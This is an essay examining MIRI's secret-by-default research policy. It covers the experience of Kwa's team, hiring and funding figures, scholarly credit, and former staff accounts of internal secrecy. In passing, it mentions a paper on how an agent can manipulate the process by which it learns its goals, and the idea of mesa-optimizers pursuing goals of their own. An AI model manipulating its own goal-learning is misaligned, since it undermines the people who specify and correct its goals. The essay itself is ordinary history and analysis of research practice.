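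Kwa worked full time from September to March and quarter time after that, so the project took up to eight months of full-time work from him. If he had heard the criticism at New Year and left, he would have saved about half of that. His colleagues might have stayed. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and Gillen planned to continue with two problems that had come up in the last month. Three years later Gillen was still in the field, announcing the new team at Resolution. Early criticism would have saved Hebbar and Gillen time only if it was correct, which nobody has shown.

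Kwa joined the team partly because everyone else might have been neglecting certain failures that Soares understood. The team didn't know that researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center that Paul Christiano founded, were already thinking about those failures, though other alignment researchers could have told it.

### Disagreement within the team

Gillen joined the dialogue to disagree. His experience was strongly positive, and he said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. He considered the security requirements basically reasonable. He found it extremely valuable that, in the last few months, Soares had looked at the team's research, pointed out where it was going wrong, and taught them to notice similar mistakes. He thought it odd to complain about a lack of concrete problems, since a large part of what they were there to learn was how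 to turn vague confusion into concrete problems. He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

Gillen and Kwa may partly have been describing different projects. Barnett noticed a "step change" around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began learning specific research methods. Kwa had gone part-time three months earlier. Gillen had arrived one month earlier, after the others had learned how to deal with Soares and could warn him about the difficulties. This would account for some of their disagreement about the mentoring, but not their disagreement about secrecy, since the rules had not changed.

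Barnett placed himself between the two. He was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had become much better at judging alignment proposals. His main complaint was that the team often lost months on things Soares did not consider promising. Soares later seemed to think the goal had always been to understand cognition, but Barnett remembered it differently. Barnett guessed that Soares had kept quiet because he wanted to see whether the team would find good directions on its own, or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett added that a mentor can also just tell people to do things, and "sometimes they will do them".

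Hebbar wrote only briefly in the dialogue and gave no opinion on secrecy. He was still somewhat excited about his current direction, which he said would not have existed without Soares's mentoring, and he did not feel short of concrete problems. Lucassen and Larsen did not take part. Two members clearly disagreed about the rules, but nobody knows which side most of the team would have favored.

### Soares's reply

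The team wrote the dialogue without Soares and contacted him afterward. He said he had only skimmed it but thought it lacked context. As he remembered it, Hebbar had proposed that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give them much of his own attention. They agreed that he would give them occasional attention, and they gave that arrangement what he called a "sad/grudging shot". He said that without that background, much of what went badly looks like a series of unforced errors.

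Soares also disputed Kwa's account of the side projects. He recalled saying that he did not see how they would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. He said this because he was trying to teach, among other things, how to follow one's own curiosity and learn from the results. Kwa tried it and reported that it felt fake. Soares added that he was not the one whose hopes were driving the project.

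This is a fair answer about the schedule. Soares had promised little time and seems to have given the team more than 200 hours, by one estimate in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, a page to which LessWrong's moderators moved many of the comments. It is a weaker answer about secrecy, because a mentor who can spare only one week in six has more reason to make sure his students can get help from someone else in the other five.

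### What publishing everything would have changed

Kwa blamed the lack of feedback on the team's inexperience, Soares's "somewhat eccentric research methodology", and difficulty communicating with Soares. He listed secrecy as a separate regret. The testimony groups these causes together, but openness would have affected them differently.

| Cause | Effect on feedback | Would it have gone if everyone had published everything? |
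|---|---|---|
| Secrecy toward outsiders | The team rarely asked anyone else for criticism | Yes |
| Secrecy inside the team | Members worked without most of Soares's detailed ideas | Only as far as he could write them down |
| Inexperience | Members were slow to see which problems were hopeless | No, though experienced readers could have helped |
| Soares's way of communicating | Members misread his aims and kept disagreements to themselves | No |

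Soares withheld most of his specific ideas about how minds and AI systems work from Kwa's team because they were close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could do good work without them and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. This reasoning is partly circular, since telling the team more was one way to raise its chance of success. Kwa thought it more likely than not that full access would have made the project more successful. He had heard former MIRI staff complain that managers gave people pieces of a project without explaining the whole, but he said his team was not given even a piece and had to invent its own approach.

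Publication would not have conveyed all of Soares's ideas to the team. Kwa had originally hoped, among other things, to write a clear account of Soares's views himself, because he thought Soares communicated badly and MIRI's published dialogues with other researchers had left many disagreements unresolved. Barnett believed that working with Soares had given him a picture of the alignment problem that nobody could really get from MIRI's public writing. Hebbar's explanation was that work on an unformalized problem depends on a particular intuition, and that one person can have enough of it to make progress without being able to pass it on.

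Kwa's team would still have been inexperienced if it had worked more openly, and he gave inexperience a lot of weight. He said an approach in this kind of research is useless unless it is both tractable and relevant. He thought people learning a skill should choose problems on which they succeed at least half the time, and his team succeeded far less often. More experienced readers could have told the team sooner that a problem was hopeless, but only if busy people had made time for unpolished notes by unknown researchers. The team could not have counted on that, since referees had struggled to see the point of even MIRI's finished papers.

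**Communication** may have done the most harm of the four. Gillen, who defended the secrecy, estimated that communication problems between Soares and the team slowed the project by a factor of about two. Nobody estimated how much harm secrecy did. Kwa said Soares often used strange analogies, including one that Kwa did not find helpful. To explain that training an AI to have some property does not mean it will learn the property well, Soares said that Kwa could be trained to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves and still not beat grandmasters.

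He also said that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood, and that this had conditioned the team to disagree with him less. Soares similarly wrote in the related discussion that his conversations with the team had caused him despair, and that an onlooker would have seen him looking pained, talking quietly and struggling for words. Another participant, apparently Barnett, said that the conversations often did not feel safe, and that Soares tended to interpret a question as the dumbest version of it. A third, apparently Gillen, thought Soares had been about as respectful as Kwa.

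Soares also lost feedback this way. Kwa disagreed with him on many points but was too afraid to bring them all up, though he thought Soares could probably have talked him out of about a third of them. Kwa had spent a year learning to think as Soares did, so he was better placed than almost any outsider to find a mistake in Soares's reasoning. Publishing the team's notes would not have made him more willing to point one out.

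Some of these problems made the others worse. A difficult mentor is less of a problem for people who can get a second opinion, which inexperienced people need most. Secrecy left the team depending heavily on a mentor who was available one week in six. Openness would have reduced that dependence, although Kwa did not think the team should have done without Soares. They had come to learn his view of the alignment problem, and Kwa said that without it, nothing would have separated them from other junior researchers.

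### Two more experienced researchers

Unlike Kwa's team, Demski was not new to research, and he had done both public and secret work at MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secretive research lacks feedback loops that public research has. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He planned to write more for public forums and perhaps academic journals, and had begun opening some of his research video calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

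He had just lost his job there, and he gave no examples to support his impression. He still thought that some work, roughly the kind that would produce dangerous AI capabilities, should stay private or even highly secret. He also wrote that there was always the idea at MIRI that if researchers came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen, but it was unclear, at least to him, exactly what. Kwa likewise complained that his team's project had no clear account of how its results would do any good. Researchers who publish find out whether anyone uses their work, which gives them some evidence about whether it is worth continuing. People who work in secret need another way to find out, and neither man seems to have had one.

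Kmett kept some of his projects at MIRI open to get more outside feedback, but his experience is weak evidence of how much agent foundations would have gained from openness. Far more people can try a new programming language and report what breaks than can say what is wrong with a half-finished theory of agency, and openness probably helps most where there are many competent critics.

### MIRI's evidence for closed settings

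MIRI, by contrast, reported that its researchers worked better in seclusion. Staff said they thought more freely on closed retreats, and those who spent 2020 living and working together in the countryside said research felt faster. In its update that year, MIRI wrote that many of its staff had long noticed an unusual number of productive conversations at small retreats for alignment researchers or effective altruists. It attributed some of this to novelty and a fixed end date, but suspected other causes too, and wanted to build a workplace that felt like that every day.

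Most of this is evidence that close contact helps, and close contact does not require secrecy. Such retreats usually bring together people from several organizations. The researchers in the countryside reported shorter feedback cycles, which having their colleagues around them would explain. Hebbar's team worked at the same organization under similar worries about leaks, but it saw its mentor every sixth week, and Kwa complained that its feedback was too slow. Both reports indicate that researchers get further when someone can answer them quickly. Only the closed retreats and rooms are evidence about secrecy itself, and MIRI described no comparison with open ones.

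Colleagues and outsiders also tend to catch different mistakes. Barnett was working on the same model as Gillen and accepted its assumptions, which helped him see that Gillen's agent could not plan to gather evidence. Shlegeris questioned whether the team had any reason to expect success. Insiders can ask that too. The group in the countryside did when it turned away from the 2017 research directions, but by then MIRI had been pursuing them for three years. If Sabien dated the failed research push correctly, it took place in 2020 and 2021, when research felt fastest.

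The announcement of the nondisclosure policy itself contains some evidence against the policy. Soares wrote there that the researchers who wrote the logical induction paper had become less confused in the process. But MIRI argued in the same post that its researchers should put less effort into exposition so that they could have more insights. Researchers who stop writing for outsiders lose some of the clarity that comes from writing, even if no outsider would have replied.

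## Did the program lose collaborators, money and credit?

Besides weaker feedback, MIRI expected its nondisclosed-by-default policy to hurt recruiting, reduce its help to researchers elsewhere, make fundraising harder and add overhead. MIRI had announced a hiring target a year earlier and it published its budgets, so outsiders can check the predictions about recruiting and money fairly well. Lost scholarly credit, which MIRI did not predict, is harder to measure.

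### Hiring

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) told supporters that it planned to double its research team over the next two years by hiring about ten people. By late November 2018 MIRI (2018) had added two, and still thought ten was possible but ambitious. Kmett joined within days. In its review of 2018, written in May 2019, MIRI counted three new researchers and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019.

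MIRI ended up at the top of that range. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff and said a ninth, due in February, would bring the team to 20. Secrecy did not stop MIRI from hiring, since five of the eight had joined in 2019, when the policy was in force.

Secrecy may still have made hiring harder, because MIRI made two other changes at the same time that could have offset its effect. MIRI was now looking for good engineers, who are far more common than the unusual mathematicians it had needed before. It also spent much more on finding them. In 2018 it paid about $170,000 for nine research interns, at wages meant to compete with what engineers could earn elsewhere, and it put still more into workshops. Nobody can count the people who stayed away because of the secrecy, but Hubinger, one of the new researchers, joined only after MIRI agreed that his work could stay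 public.

Most of this growth was also for the private program. MIRI was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace", generally from people it had met through LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, visits and its summer fellowship. Interest in the mathematical work had been growing fast. More than 170 people applied for the 30 places in the 2018 fellowship, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. They applied months before MIRI announced the policy, so the figures indicate how many potential recruits MIRI could lose. But MIRI later made no effort to expand the agent foundations team, so its small size was partly MIRI's choice.

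MIRI hoped to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Instead, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that some staff on the private research directions were leaving, as MIRI turned away from work that had particularly suited them. MIRI gave no names or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the new researchers stayed. Those who left presumably could not show a future employer much of their work.

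MIRI continued to collaborate with other institutions on public work. In 2019 Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, by then at DeepMind, argued that alignment researchers should favor approaches that work without detailed models of humans. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate at Oxford, and three DeepMind researchers published a paper on how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. MIRI named no outside partners for the new research directions, where Soares had expected the policy to hurt collaboration.

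### A workshop that was also a job interview

MIRI found most of its recruits through the workshops on AI risk that it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. It held eight a year in 2018 and 2019, and planned ten for 2020. Of the people who attended in 2018, MIRI hired one full time and took four as interns. About ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others went to work for other safety organizations.

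Arthur Milchior, a logician and programmer, went to one of these workshops hoping to get an internship. In *AIRCS Workshop* (2020), he described why he failed. Shlegeris, then MIRI's recruiter, had given him a paid two-day programming project and invited him to California before seeing the result. Participants at the workshop did "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling at that moment. Milchior found it extremely awkward to be honest about his feelings in front of people who might hire him. Half a week later, MIRI told him it did not want to go further for now.

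Shlegeris replied under the post that Milchior was really smart and a good programmer, and had done well on the project. Before the workshop, Shlegeris had guessed that Milchior did not know enough about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, and the workshop persuaded him he was right. Milchior could not recall anyone telling him this. He had thought MIRI might want good developers and let them learn the rest. MIRI had encouraged that idea in 2018 by telling applicants they did not need a doctorate, research experience or an explicit background in machine learning.

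Kmett, who had been to about eight or ten of the workshops, told Milchior that an expert on logic and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines) was exactly what he had needed at that moment. So Milchior helped one of MIRI's researchers, and MIRI then turned him away for knowing too little about its field. The decision was defensible, because a small group in a hurry could not train everyone who might be useful. But a group that published its open problems could have kept getting Milchior's help without hiring him.

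This is only one candidate's experience, and he did not mean it as a complaint. He said he had appreciated the workshop, and MIRI linked to his post in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Salamon pointed out that the workshops were only partly for recruiting, since the organizers also hoped to lead people to other careers in AI safety.

His case does illustrate MIRI's prediction that sharing less research would give it fewer chances to try out collaborations. An open group can watch how a stranger handles its actual problems, but MIRI could not show candidates most of its private work. Shlegeris, who spent about half his time on that work, warned people in 2019 that he could not answer many questions about it. MIRI had to rely more on coding tests, familiarity with AI safety, and several days of personal contact. The last two favor people already in the circle.

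### A donor who could not read the research

Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a job in finance, published a yearly review of AI safety organizations for people deciding where to give. He compared what each had produced with what it spent. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, told readers who only wanted to know Larks's favorite organizations to skip to his conclusions.

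Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI and had donated to it for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. He accepted that some safety research might have to be secret. If donors refused to support such research, he wrote in his review of 2018, they would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. But if they paid anyone who claimed to have important secrets, charlatans could take advantage of them. Even honest researchers might stay silent because they had nothing worth publishing, or because they enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets.

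He considered having major donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but said that if MIRI was doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret from him. He concluded that he could not in good faith donate to MIRI that year, given its lack of disclosure. He also cited its large reserves and its budget, which was bigger than that of almost any other organization he reviewed. He repeated his objection to the secrecy a year later.

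A reader who still favored giving to MIRI answered that its papers had rarely affected his opinion, since most of them had confused him. He trusted its leaders' thinking, which he could judge from their essays on the dangers of AI. He also doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's research much more when it was public. Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a large grant after an expert praised logical induction. The policy was therefore more likely to put off donors like Larks, who looked for results, than donors who already trusted MIRI's leaders.

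### Where the money came from

MIRI's biggest funder was not put off. Its support more than tripled between 2018 and 2020, while MIRI's spending about doubled.

| Year | MIRI's spending | From Open Philanthropy | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | $1.4 million | About 37% |
| 2019 | About $6 million | About $2.31 million | About 39% |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | $4.38 million | About 59% |
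| 2021 | $6–7.5 million (forecast) | $4.38 million | 58–73% |

According to MIRI (2019), Open Philanthropy had begun setting grant sizes by averaging the votes of a committee made up of its staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations. This is close to Larks's idea of insiders who vouch for private work, although neither organization said whether committee members had seen any of MIRI's private work. The size of the 2019 grant is unclear, since MIRI reported $2,112,500 over two years and Open Philanthropy reported $2,652,500. The table uses MIRI's figure.

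In 2020 the committee awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, which MIRI called its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. It was already skeptical of MIRI's research before most of it became private, and it gave more money afterward despite remaining skeptical.

MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. It said that it had already received strong support, that its research was in transition, and that it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. So it had enough money, but it had little to tell donors because it had just announced that its main program had largely failed.

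Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than before. In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, about $3.7 million of it from these other donors. By 21 December 2020 they had given about $2 million that year, including $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI had expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and got half of that. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, had recommended grants worth $529,000 in 2018 but gave $100,000 in the spring of 2020. Even with Open Philanthropy's larger contribution, MIRI spent about $1 million more than it received in 2020.

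This is consistent with donors like Larks leaving, but there are other explanations. The total for 2018 included a single gift of $1.02 million from a cryptocurrency investor. December is normally a good month for donations, and MIRI did not run a campaign in December 2020. Because Open Philanthropy was paying for more than half of MIRI's budget, a donor could also reasonably decide that a smaller organization needed the money more, which was part of Larks's reasoning. MIRI was already losing small donors before the policy could have had much effect. In 2018, when the policy was public for only the last few weeks, the number of contributors fell by 16 percent to 637, and the number of new ones fell by 27 percent.

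Two donors more than replaced whatever money MIRI lost in this way. In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced an anonymous gift of cryptocurrency, which MIRI had sold for about $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of this a year through 2024 and the rest in 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million more. Together, the gifts would have covered more than two and a half years of spending at the 2020 rate.

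Both donors had supported MIRI in 2017 or earlier, before the policy, and both gave in cryptocurrency. Their gifts are better evidence of old loyalty and new wealth than of what they thought of secret research. A new organization with the same policy and no public record could not have counted on such donors. For MIRI, though, the predicted loss of funding did little harm. Open Philanthropy and a few rich supporters paid for the research, and when the agent foundations team closed in 2024, $5.6 million of the anonymous gift was still reserved for 2025.

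MIRI never published an estimate of how much overhead secrecy caused. The best evidence is that Kwa's team struggled to work out what it could share.

### Two forthcoming papers

In November 2018 MIRI told donors about two forthcoming papers, one by Soares on his solution to the original tiling problem and one that became *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It described its other recent results in agent foundations as relatively small by comparison. Hubinger and his co-authors began to release their paper within about six months, but Soares's does not appear to have come out.

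*Risks from Learned Optimization* prompted research outside MIRI. MIRI reported that Garrabrant thought it was about as important as *Embedded Agency* as an explanation of the main difficulties in alignment. It also helped MIRI recruit Hubinger, who went from intern to staff member.

Formal citations probably understate the program's influence. In his review of 2021, Larks discussed a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about a system that learns by imitation, with limits on how much harm it can do. A blog post about the paper made clear that it was about "mesa-optimizers", Hubinger and his colleagues' term for learned systems that pursue goals of their own. The paper itself never used the term, and Larks suspected that this was because of academic reviewers. If he was right, the idea may have lost some credit in the academic literature even though it had been published.

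Soares has published only a sentence and a footnote about his solution, in 2018. If another mathematician publishes a solution, that person will get the credit and deserve it, because nobody else can check or use a proof that Soares kept to himself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since published their own tiling results.

But secrecy in the strict sense may not be to blame. Soares promised a paper, so he presumably did not think the result was too dangerous to release. He explained the delay by saying that he no longer spent much time writing papers. That was part of the same change of strategy, but a group worried only about dangerous ideas could have kept those private and still written up the harmless ones. He may also have found a mistake in the proof or lost interest in it.

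The two papers would probably not have had the same reception anyway. *Risks from Learned Optimization* described a danger that anyone who trains neural networks could understand. The tiling problem came out of work on agents that reason by formal proof, and even sympathetic reviewers doubted that advanced AI would reason that way. Eisenstat's tiling result is a closer comparison. MIRI made it public but reported no response like the one it described for *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Soares might still have earned the respect of a few specialists by publishing, and they could have built on his proof.

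### Who thought of it first?

MIRI knew that others might find its results independently if it waited to publish. The closest thing to a documented case is that Kwa found researchers at the Alignment Research Center were already thinking about failures he had thought only Soares might understand.

This does not prove that the center's researchers found the problems independently. Christiano, who founded the center, had been discussing alignment with MIRI's staff for years, and MIRI held a workshop on his research agenda in 2017. Ideas could have traveled in either direction. MIRI lost credit for influencing others if the ideas came from it, and lost the chance to show that it had seen the problems first if the center found them independently. A dated public document would have made the history clearer, and Kwa would have learned from it sooner that Soares was not alone.

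The center's staff were also among the few outsiders who could have used MIRI's insights. If they had to work out something Soares already understood, they lost time they could have spent on the next problem. Kwa did not say how closely the two groups' ideas matched, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Silence and poor explanation

MIRI also lost credit for work that was never secret. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) included a "belated" announcement of Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, which had come out the year before. In May 2019 MIRI described a framework by Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that brings logical induction closer to standard probability theory by having an ordinary Bayesian reasoner regularly receive and trust the beliefs of a logical inductor. MIRI openly discussed whether this was cheating, but nobody had yet written the framework up, so other researchers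 could hardly be expected to cite it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Demski won recognition for the problems MIRI worked on by explaining them clearly. Larks found it a very intuitive account, but thought that little of it would be new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible writing. The reader who defended MIRI to Larks had spent years trying to follow the research, and said this was the first time he felt he understood what guided it. Many of the problems had been public since 2014, so MIRI could have explained them clearly years earlier without revealing anything new.

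Much of the recognition MIRI received came from people close to it. In 2018 Garrabrant took first place in one round of the AI Alignment Prize and second in the next, Kosoy won the third round, and Garrabrant and Demski shared first place in the fourth with Alex Turner, who was not at MIRI. The organizers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, were active on LessWrong, where many of MIRI's staff and supporters also wrote. MIRI's researchers thus received plenty of praise from readers who shared their assumptions but much less from the wider field, and writing for an inner circle gave them little practice at persuading outsiders.

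By their own account, MIRI's senior staff had never been good at explaining their work. The 2018 policy made this worse because, as MIRI acknowledged in a footnote, they no longer prioritized trying. MIRI also encouraged researchers to worry less about a wide audience even when they wrote for the public. Some of the credit MIRI lost through poor explanation after 2018 was therefore due to the policy.

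In 2023, when MIRI was turning to public communication, a member of its staff admitted that it had historically not communicated its research very well, partly because it had been "keeping our work secret on purpose" and partly because "communicating is hard". The staff member wanted to explain the technical work better but had more urgent things to explain, such as why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI.

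## What did former staff say about the working environment, and how was it answered?

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, said that by 2017 its researchers were keeping secrets from each other as well as from outsiders. She had chosen MIRI over a machine learning job at Google, and she contributed to logical induction. She described her time there in two 2021 LessWrong posts, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* and *Occupational Infohazards*. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that ran workshops with MIRI, and an infohazard is information that may do harm if it spreads. Much of both posts is about her private life and the social circle around the two organizations, but some is about how people at MIRI did research.

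Taylor wrote that she did some of her best research during her years at MIRI, and that she was not sad to have gone there instead of Google or a university. She really liked MIRI in 2015 and 2016, but thought things went bad in 2017.

Soares, Taylor's former boss, replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognized some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him, as he said she regularly had in the period before she left. He also praised her work at MIRI. Both were remembering events from about four years earlier, and Taylor quoted no written version of any rule.

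### A rule between colleagues

Taylor wrote that MIRI told her and other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that fact. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, whom she later named as Soares, and he would connect people doing similar work.

Soares remembered this differently. He wrote that various researchers wanted to do closed research, and that there was much discussion of how much they could keep private. A project's leader could keep its results and direction secret, but people debated whether the list of members could be secret too, and whether one team naming its members would expose another, perhaps hypothetical, team that wanted to stay hidden. Soares recalled trying to get everyone to stop rehashing these questions and go back to research, and telling them to come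 to him if they had trouble.

Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the policy come from the top down at a meeting, even if researchers had first asked for it. She complained about it at the time and thought MIRI might have changed it afterward. She added that when she recently said such a policy had once existed, Yudkowsky did not disagree. The two accounts agree that MIRI had closed projects, that there were worries about revealing who belonged to them, and that Soares was the person to see, but they differ on whether he gave an order or offered help.

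Taylor left 17 months before MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy. Some of MIRI's research was already secret before the announcement, which complicates comparisons of its output before and after.

A ban on asking can make sense, because if only people with secrets refuse to answer, their refusal reveals that they have secrets, so everyone has to refuse. But Taylor pointed out that MIRI could have let people say they were on a secret project without saying which one. The stricter rule hid only who was on such a project, and she thought nobody could learn much about AI from that. She inferred that the rule had some other motive, such as controlling people by isolating them. A badly designed rule is weak evidence of such a motive, since Soares's account of people trying to end a tedious argument would explain it just as well.

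Several commenters defended secrecy between colleagues as normal practice. One wrote that people who do classified work for the government often can't discuss a project with members of their own group, or even admit that it exists. Another explained that organizations limit what even trustworthy staff know because everyone slips occasionally, and people who know less can reveal less. It was also suggested that a group should set up its rules before it finds anything dangerous, since afterward may be too late.

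These are good reasons for some internal secrecy, but they don't show that MIRI's version was sensible. The commenter who described classified work didn't know how MIRI applied its rules, and took no position on whether its secrets deserved protection. The comparison also suits engineering better than exploratory mathematics. An engineer on a classified aircraft has a defined part to build, and someone senior knows how the parts fit together. At MIRI, nobody could know in advance which ideas would fit together. It had about ten researchers in 2017, which makes about 45 pairs of people who might have had something useful to tell each other. Under the rule as Taylor remembered it, Soares had to spot the connections between their work himself, while also running the organization.

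*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says it would be better for the best researchers in dangerous areas to join one organization that is open on the inside and closed to the outside, and that MIRI did not live up to its potential to be that organization. MIRI's 2018 case for privacy also relied on internal openness, because researchers were supposed to think more freely once they could discuss any idea with colleagues. If they could not ask a colleague what she was working on, MIRI had the drawbacks of secrecy without all of the benefits. MIRI may have fixed this by 2018, although Kwa's team still did not hear most of Soares's ideas four years later.

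### Secret reasons for secrecy

Taylor's broadest complaint was that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary, a situation she called a "black hole at the center of the organization". MIRI asked a lot of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims about its potential impact. In her account, it suppressed the information they could have used to judge those claims, on the grounds that it was dangerous, and also suppressed what they needed to judge whether it was dangerous.

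This is one witness's interpretation, and it is partly out of date because MIRI published its general reasons for privacy in 2018. But outsiders still could not tell whether any particular result was dangerous.

As an example of how this affected researchers, Taylor originally wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there and someone only had to put them together. She wrote that he would not tell her how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor, who had studied machine learning at Stanford, thought this was a ridiculous expectation. She pointed out that mathematicians of the 15th and 16th centuries also kept their methods secret, but proved they had them by winning mathematical duels. She thought people at MIRI used an impression of superior knowledge to dismiss those who disagreed, without ever having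 to demonstrate that knowledge.

Soares said that he had been arguing with Taylor, who was confident that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. He thought such confidence required positive knowledge, and had told her in exasperation that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. He denied claiming to have identified those insights. Taylor amended her post to say that he had not meant to call this likely, but she still thought her interpretation had been reasonable.

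Soares's version is easier to believe because his argument didn't depend on a secret. But secrecy probably made the misunderstanding harder to clear up. In an ordinary research group, someone who hears a remark like that can ask which insights the speaker means and learn that the speaker has none in mind, but when some colleagues really do have secrets, a vague answer can look like hidden knowledge.

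Taylor also wrote that MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing anything on AI might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm of concealing it. Secrecy seemed to her to have become more important than a decent pace of research, which she considered a losing strategy for a group that wanted safety research to advance faster than the rest of AI. A friend who visited MIRI briefly got the impression that it mainly wanted to avoid being responsible for a dangerous AI. The friend's opinion adds little, and Taylor is otherwise the only witness to this imbalance. MIRI's 2018 announcement did discuss the drawbacks of secrecy, so its leaders had considered them by then.

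### Critics and outsiders

Taylor made several smaller claims about research and open discussion at MIRI. The replies cleared up some of them.

| Taylor's claim | What others said | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret, without specifying most of the harm it feared. | | One witness |
| People discouraged her from posting an estimate of when AI would arrive, because open discussion would bring it sooner. | | One witness |
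| Soares was unhappy that a particular critic was distracting his employees. | Soares recalled asking a researcher about a different visitor, then leaving them alone. Taylor said she had heard the story secondhand. | Disputed |
| MIRI's leaders told her it was naive to hope that DeepMind would stop dangerous research if it heard good arguments. | Soares said he meant that persuasion might take too long, and that a solution to alignment would persuade people better. | Partly corroborated |
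| MIRI's blog was more positive about OpenAI than Soares really was. | According to Taylor, Soares admitted posting "political banalities" there. | Corroborated |
| Someone told her that she could doubt short timelines only if she thought she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. | Kosoy called the speaker very misguided. Taylor added that Yudkowsky would reject the argument too. | One witness |

Taylor also wrote that Salamon, then head of CFAR, objected to an outside critic because he was lowering someone's opinion of Yudkowsky, which would leave the community without an agreed leader. Salamon later said she had instead been concerned that the critic was biased, because he selectively lowered people's opinions and did not raise them. Taylor found talking with this critic more helpful than talking with anyone else in 2017, so pressure to avoid him would have meant losing useful criticism, at least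 for her.

The exchange about DeepMind helps explain why MIRI put so little effort into outreach. If its leaders expected other laboratories to respond to finished solutions but not to arguments, they had little reason to share unfinished work. But people at those laboratories were among the few who could have found mistakes in it.

The admission about the blog is relevant to how outsiders read MIRI's other public statements. When Taylor objected to the OpenAI post in 2017, Soares told her that it was not a lie, because "excited" can describe a strong feeling without implying a good one. He later said that people could always ask him whether he was speaking for MIRI or for himself. His answers give outsiders some reason to discount cheerful language in MIRI's reports on its private research, although MIRI did not hide the failure of that program.

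Taylor thought that a sense of special importance made MIRI more insular. Leaders said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. MIRI had to produce a complete formal theory of values, decisions and self-improvement before the rest of the world combined could build AGI, and it was expected to succeed largely because its members were "actually trying" and others were not. She wrote that such beliefs can stop a group from learning from other sources. Soares replied that his own thinking was not especially centered on MIRI, and that he regularly urged all AGI research teams to plan concretely for how their technology could end the danger.

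A commenter on Taylor's first post who had never been to the Bay Area compared the problem to a computer search. The commenter argued that much of research is trying many approaches, most of which fail, so it benefits from having many researchers. A group that thinks only its own members can do the work excludes most of them, and may try to compensate by making its few members extraordinary. The commenter recalled putting great effort into self-improvement in graduate school while other students who didn't worry about it got more done.

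This argument is weaker if MIRI was right that deconfusion must happen largely in sequence, because people then cannot divide up the search as easily. But even a long chain of reasoning benefits from someone who can point out an early mistake.

### Leverage Research and CFAR

Taylor organized her first post around a comparison with Leverage Research, which a former member had just publicly accused of harming its staff psychologically. The comparison drew more objections than any other part of the post. Kosoy, a research associate who was funded by MIRI but not employed there, thought there was much more evidence of bad faith at Leverage, and that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were probably acting in good faith. She also thought that MIRI's valuable public research was some evidence against abuse, though not an excuse for it. Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR wrote in the same discussion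 that the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind.

Taylor did not think MIRI was unusually bad, so anyone who cites her posts as proof that it was exceptionally abusive is going further than she did. She told Kosoy that, despite the problems she had described, MIRI was, as far as she could tell, the organization with the most integrity in AI safety research.

Kosoy was much more sympathetic to the criticism of MIRI's secrecy. The rule between colleagues concerned her most, partly because she had never heard of it. She could accept that only some employees should know certain secrets, but thought it "very extreme" to hide even the existence of a project and make people go through an executive. She wished MIRI had told its supporters about this, and thought it was overconfident in its ability to choose a good direction without outside critics. She was fairly close to MIRI,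 so her surprise suggests either that it kept its internal rules very quiet or that the rule was short-lived and informal.

A pseudonymous commenter also described heavy pressure at CFAR to defer to Salamon, giving as an example a change of mind about AI timelines that spread through the staff almost overnight. Sabien, who worked there full time from October 2015 to October 2018 and has also worked at MIRI, said much of this did not match his experience. He said ideas Salamon liked got more attention, but nobody tried to suppress the others. Another person on the staff from 2016 to 2020 said the account did not reflect their experience at all and that parts of it were flatly false.

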